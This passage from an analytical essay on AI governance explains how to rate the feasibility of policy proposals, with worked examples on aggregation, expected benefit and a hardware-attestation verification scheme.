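Brutschin and colleagues tried to limit this kind of compensation by using a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. One low score pulls a geometric mean down sharply, which limits compensation when high scores are good. But they were scoring concerns, for which high scores are bad, so the geometric mean makes one serious problem look smaller than an ordinary average would. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, a scenario with three low concerns and one high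 concern has an ordinary average of 1.5 and a geometric mean of about 1.3. Their institutional finding is clear because they also reported each dimension separately.

Prabhakar and colleagues, aware that totals can mislead, advise readers to start with the category results and the evidence behind them, and not to treat small differences as meaningful until several evaluators have tested the framework. Combining the questions also does less harm here because they score policies that governments have already adopted, so they don't need to forecast adoption. Someone using the same average to choose between proposed laws would need to forecast it.

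### Usefulness and likelihood of adoption

Suppose an AI company can choose between two safety standards. Under one, outside auditors visit every quarter, and the company can't start a large training run without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the other, the company audits itself and reports anything it considers dangerous. The company is more likely to accept the second standard, but that standard would probably prevent less harm. Some writers on AI governance call this the usefulness–feasibility trade-off.

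One way to rate a proposal is to define "feasibility" as the likelihood that someone will put it into practice and "usefulness" as how much it would reduce risk if they did, then multiply the two to get the expected benefit. A strict standard that would reduce risk by 100 units and has a 10% chance of adoption has an expected benefit of 10. A mild one that would reduce risk by 15 units and has a 60% chance has an expected benefit of 9, so the easier proposal is not automatically the better one to campaign for.

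A mild standard can also make a strict one less likely by using up political attention. If adopting the mild standard cut the strict one's chance of adoption from 10% to 3%, the gain of 15 units would still exceed the expected loss of 7. If the strict standard were worth 300 units instead of 100, the expected loss would be 21 units, which is more than the gain.

The trade-off has exceptions. Good cybersecurity reduces risk and also protects a company's secrets, so companies have their own reasons to want it. Legislators may care less than companies do about how burdensome a rule is. The trade-off also concerns adoption, not engineering or administration, so a proposal that is harder to pass, such as a pause, may still be easier to verify.

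"Usefulness" should also be broken into parts, because people may ignore a rule that a government has adopted. *Improving Climate Change Mitigation Analysis* (2020) separates three things. Roughly, technical potential is how much an action could achieve if everyone took it, initiative feasibility is whether a programme to encourage it can get started, and behavioral plasticity is how many people would respond. If an AI standard could prevent 80% of a certain kind of accident but only half of developers followed it, it would prevent about 40%, assuming the developers were otherwise alike. It would prevent far less if the most careless developers were the ones who ignored it.

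### A vague claim written out in full

Take the claim "Governments can verify which AI model a company is running." This matters because a company could submit one model for safety tests and then sell access to another. Here is how an adviser might state the claim in full:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Actor | A certification body set up jointly by the United States and the United Kingdom |
| Version | Secure hardware signs a record of which model produced each answer, for models that five named companies offer through cloud services |
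| Standard | The body detects at least 95% of substitutions by a company that doesn't have a state's resources |
| Date | End of 2029 |
| Assumptions for the technical and organizational answers | Both governments require the scheme and fund it by the end of 2027, and nobody finds a cheap way to steal the signing keys |
| Technical answer | *Likely.* Cloud companies already sell the secure hardware, and Ansari expects that connecting it to AI services would take two to three years. The 95% standard still needs a trial. |
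| Organizational answer | *Uncertain.* The body would have to be created, and it would compete for the same scarce experts as other AI evaluators. |
| Political answer | *Unlikely.* Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but only voluntarily, and Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. |

A critic can now dispute one answer without rejecting the others. Readers can also easily see how changing the details would affect the answers. With a deadline at the end of 2027, the technical answer would become "unlikely". If the companies ran the scheme without an independent body, the organizational answer would be "no". If the adversary were a state, the technical answer would be much less favourable, since Ansari rates attestation as only partly effective against states.

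The technical and organizational answers assume that both governments want the scheme, but the political answer can't, because whether they want it is part of the political question. Giving separate answers also avoids the ambiguity of Scher and Thiergart's "Low" rating.

The full statement is too long for a headline or a speech. A reasonable short version is "Engineers could probably build this by 2029, but nobody is ready to run it and governments will probably not adopt it." That takes a few seconds longer to say than "It's feasible" but is much harder to misunderstand.

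### False precision and missing expertise

One objection is that three ratings only look more scientific than one, and Ansari's readiness scores show that this worry is reasonable. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same score. Agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Changing one rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. The adversary and fit ratings had no second rater.

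Small errors also grow when people combine estimates. Suppose an expert puts the three probabilities for a proposal at 60%, 50% and 20%, which gives a 6% chance of success. If each estimate could be 10 percentage points too high or too low, the overall chance could be anywhere from 2% to about 13%, so reporting only "6%" would be misleading.

Merging the three ratings into one doesn't remove their uncertainty. Someone who calls the proposal's feasibility "low" has either made all three guesses or forgotten one, and readers can't tell which. It is better to express each rating as a range or a word such as "likely", and to give the evidence for it. Numbers are worth adding when someone has to compare proposals or will later check the forecast.

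The other objection is that specialists rate only what they know. An engineer may rate technical feasibility and leave the organizational and political ratings blank, and readers may then assume that the proposal has no problems in those areas. Readers have already made this mistake with studies that openly limited themselves to technical feasibility.

Prabhakar and colleagues have a useful rule for missing evidence. They give a score of 1 only when a search supports the conclusion that a provision is absent. If the evidence can't settle the question, they mark the item "not scorable" and report how much of the framework they could score. However, they also leave unscored items out of the average, which can inflate the score of a proposal whose weakest part nobody has studied. When a proposal needs all three kinds of feasibility, it is safer to mark any unstudied kind "not assessed" and give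 no overall verdict until someone has assessed it.

You can usually find a second and third specialist, but they have to rate the same version, so they should agree on it, and on the actor, standard and date, before rating separately. Prabhakar and colleagues also recommend keeping the original scores after evaluators have discussed their differences. That way, if a diplomat's doubts about whether China would sign lead an engineer to lower an estimate of whether the device would work, readers can see the change.
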